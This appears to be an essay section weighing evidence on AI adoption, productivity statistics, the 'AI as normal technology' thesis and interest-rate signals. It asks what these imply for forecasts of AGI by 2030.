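People who count as using AI may also use it rarely. In August 2026 Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. If the daily users each got 10% more done and nobody else gained anything, output would rise by 1.6%, or about 0.4% a year since ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth varies by more than that for other reasons, so AI could be helping these people a good deal without economists being able to detect the effect in national statistics. The effect would be much easier to detect if AI did most of their work.

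AI has hardly raised profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 80% of those who used AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

Some of the individual gains may be imaginary. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at American firms were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Real gains can also disappear inside a company. If an analyst writes a report in two days instead of four, but it then waits three weeks for a manager's approval, the client gets it hardly any sooner. *The AI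 Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) gives such bottlenecks as one reason gains on single tasks haven't added up to gains for the economy.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, and it may include layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Managers have also expected more cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% of the next year's respondents said it had.

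The best-known estimate of AI's effect on GDP is often misread, because it covers only spending and leaves out any gains from using AI. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. He explains that the effect is small because most of the money goes on imported equipment. The 0.3% would be much the same if the finished data centres stood idle. Furman calls the signs of gains from using AI "debatable and not large". 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that in July Furman guessed AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

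AI companies' revenue fits the sceptical view least well. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Revenue is better evidence of demand than a survey, because customers have to pay. Still, $100 billion is only half a per cent of Erdil's $20 trillion, and growth isn't guaranteed. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before. Customers are clearly buying something useful, but it isn't yet a replacement for their staff.

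### Electric motors and the J-curve

Capable technologies have spread slowly before. The standard example is the economic historian Paul David's study of how American factories switched to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners arranged the machines around the shafts. Many early buyers of electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That took new buildings, new management and differently trained workers. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites David as dating the change to after 1914–17, more than thirty years after Edison opened his first central power station.

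A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies making the most money from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work.

The comparison with electricity shows that a good technology can spread slowly, but not that today's AI is good enough. Many technologies have spread slowly because they weren't very useful. Even if AI is like electricity, the lag need not last for decades, because companies can change software faster than they can rebuild a factory.

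Companies have to spend money on reorganising before they benefit from it. When a company pays people to redesign its work, statisticians record their hours but mostly don't count the new way of working as something the company has produced. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve.

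Furman told 冯 that some firms have become less productive while they work out how to use AI, most haven't used it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. If all firms were the same size, and the successful 10% had raised productivity by 10% while another 20% had lost 5% as they reorganised, the gains and losses would cancel and national productivity wouldn't change.

This explanation makes low productivity today compatible with almost any future, so it can be tested only when the gains are due. Economists disagree about whether the gains have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that the "harvest phase" had started, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI in revised data a month later. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most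 of their analysis in June, think the faster growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but that pattern has changed little over time. Carollo and colleagues' view looks stronger so far, because an effect of AI should be widening the gap between those industries and the rest.

### "AI as normal technology"

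The fullest case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did, with people and institutions staying in control of it.

Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat a new method, the products built on it and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, illustrate the stages with language models, AI code editors and people who use AI to create simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't bring a sudden change in the economy.

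Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none uses the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because developers can't foresee every situation in which a complicated model will be used. They describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors would do only after suspecting an infection.

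The sepsis tool seems a better example of a capability limit than of slow adoption, because hospitals adopted it and it didn't work. When a regulator requires developers to prove that a system is reliable, the delay is due partly to the regulator and partly to the system itself, and adoption figures can't separate the two.

Elsewhere, the essay puts more weight on habits and organisations. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Much of a company's knowledge is only in its employees' heads, so developers have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each new version had to be safe enough to try on a road.

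Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. This makes the argument robust, but it also means it can't rule out AGI by 2030 if AGI is defined by capability. They would probably answer that such an AGI matters less than people suppose, because both benefits and dangers come mainly from deployment. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually rather than all at once, but they call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

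The two have since defended the essay without changing its main claim. In a later guide, as daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises it, they repeat that instant access to a tool is different from integrating it into work. They find a compromise with *AI 2027* difficult because the sides assume different things about how technology affects society. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts their points about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, which could be true on either side's timeline.

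Recent results cast doubt on two of the essay's predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, which had trailed by 20 points in spring 2025. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result clearly refutes the essay, since a tie doesn't show that AI is better, and many donors are happy to give, so donating may not be against their interests. But both predictions rest on the assumption that people were already close to the best possible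 performance, which now looks doubtful for persuasion.

### What laboratories need from everyone else

People who expect AGI soon reply that AGI is defined by what a system can do, not by how widely it is used. The fastest way to build it may be for a few companies to automate their own research. That requires only a few thousand researchers to adopt AI, and they have. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, when about three quarters of American workplaces used no AI. If automated research works as the AI Futures Project expects, AI that outdoes top experts could exist before most firms have changed anything.

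But those few companies depend on everyone else for money. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the data centres planned in the United States would require investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. In 2026, five of the largest technology companies are on course, for the first time, to invest more than their businesses bring in, so they increasingly rely on lenders. If customers don't buy enough AI, lenders may lend less, and companies would have less computing power for the next models. Slow adoption could therefore delay AGI even if the AI itself were excellent.

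AI laboratories may also need data from outside the field, as Tadepalli pointed out, and some of it comes only from real use. For example, other companies hold most of the evidence about which insurance or sales decisions turned out well. Some won't share it, and privacy law restricts what others can share. If developers can learn how a job is done only by putting AI to work in it, then capability depends on adoption.

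An AI lab could pay experts for feedback, though, instead of waiting for the whole economy to adopt its products. The US government's classification lists more than 800 occupations. Hiring 50 experts in each of 800 occupations for a year, at $100,000 each, would cost $4 billion, less than half of what Amodei projected for a single training run. It would be harder to shorten the wait for results. If a manager needs two years to learn whether a hiring decision was good, there is time for only two rounds of such feedback before the end of 2030. The objection is therefore strongest for work whose results take a long time to appear. An AI that learned from as few examples as a person does would need far less of this feedback, so the dispute again depends on data efficiency.

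### Interest rates and other market signals

Investors have their own money at stake, so market prices might provide a more careful forecast than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AGI soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for old age. Both expectations reduce lending and increase borrowing, which raises rates.

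Economists often write the relationship as

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, *g* is 1.5% and γ is 1, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone were sure that growth was about to jump to 10%, the rate would be 11%.

Because rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. US Treasury figures put the 30-year real rate at about 1.5% then and about 2.5% in late 2025. Expecting AGI would raise rates, but government borrowing or the AI boom itself could also explain the increase. In Furman's simulation, spending on data centres raises interest rates even if nobody expects AGI.

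Even in theory, interest rates respond only weakly to a moderate chance of AGI. Suppose the 30-year rate would be 2.5% without AGI, and that AGI would raise growth from 1.5% to 10% a year, starting at the end of 2031.

| Chance that AGI raises growth this way | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 9.6% |

The rate barely moves at first because a bond pays out whether or not AGI arrives, and its payment is worth over eight times as much to people who haven't become rich. Even a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone would raise the rate only to about 3.2%. Low rates are therefore fair evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they can't show whether investors put the chance at 2% or 20%. (Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 usually expects a further chance in the 2030s, which would raise rates more.)

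Other reasons also suggest that interest rates are a poor guide. Investors know no more about AI than the superforecasters and researchers who underestimated its progress. An investor who disagrees with the market can bet on higher rates, but may lose money for years before being proved right, and can't collect if humanity goes extinct. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. If it brought something new, such as a treatment that added thirty healthy years, people might save more to afford it. The argument from rates also concerns growth rather than the arrival of AGI, so low rates today would be correct if AGI arrived in 2030 but spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

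Investors expect large profits from AI despite its slow adoption, but large profits don't require AGI. According to Furman, seven companies have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT came out, while the rest of the American market rose by about half. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the technology companies' spending plans are consistent with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That is a huge improvement for one industry, but far less than one would expect from a machine that could do virtually all cognitive work.

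### Separating a capability limit from an adoption lag

AI companies are the most informative firms to watch because they have the fewest reasons to adopt AI slowly. Their employees know the technology, they can use it at cost, and they have already reorganised around it. If they still need people for most of their accounting, sales and legal work in 2029, habit won't be a convincing explanation. Headcount alone could mislead, because a company whose revenue is growing severalfold may hire more people even while AI does most of the work.

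Other firms that have rebuilt their work around AI would provide a broader test. A fair test would choose firms by how thoroughly they had reorganised, before anyone knew the results. That rules out McKinsey's "high performers", about 6% of its respondents, because McKinsey selects them partly by how much profit they attribute to AI. If most of the reorganised firms gained a lot, and gained more with each new model, adoption lag would explain much of the weakness in the national figures. If they gained a little and then stopped improving, the AI itself would more likely be the limit. New companies would also be a useful test, since they have no old ways of working to replace. A start-up with ten employees should be able to take business from a firm with a thousand if AI can do the other 990 jobs.

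Coding agents took off in the months before spring 2026. The models had improved, while programmers' habits and the law had hardly changed, so weak AI had probably been holding back adoption in programming. That supports the sceptics' reading of 2025, but it also means that adoption can catch up within months once a tool is good enough.

A recession might reveal more about what AI can do than several years of growth. *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that Goldman regards the expected wave as delayed. If firms cut staff in the next recession, they will find out whether AI can keep the same work going without them, and so whether it was already more capable than the employment figures suggested.

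Today's adoption figures should move a forecast only slightly. Suppose adoption this shallow had an 85% chance in 2026 if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 95% chance if it isn't. A 20% forecast of AGI by 2030 would then fall to about 18%. Continued reliance on people at firms that had already reorganised around AI would lower the forecast much more. If most of those firms still needed people for most of their cognitive work at the end of 2028, and that outcome were four times as likely without AGI by 2030 as with it, the same 20% forecast would fall to about 6%.
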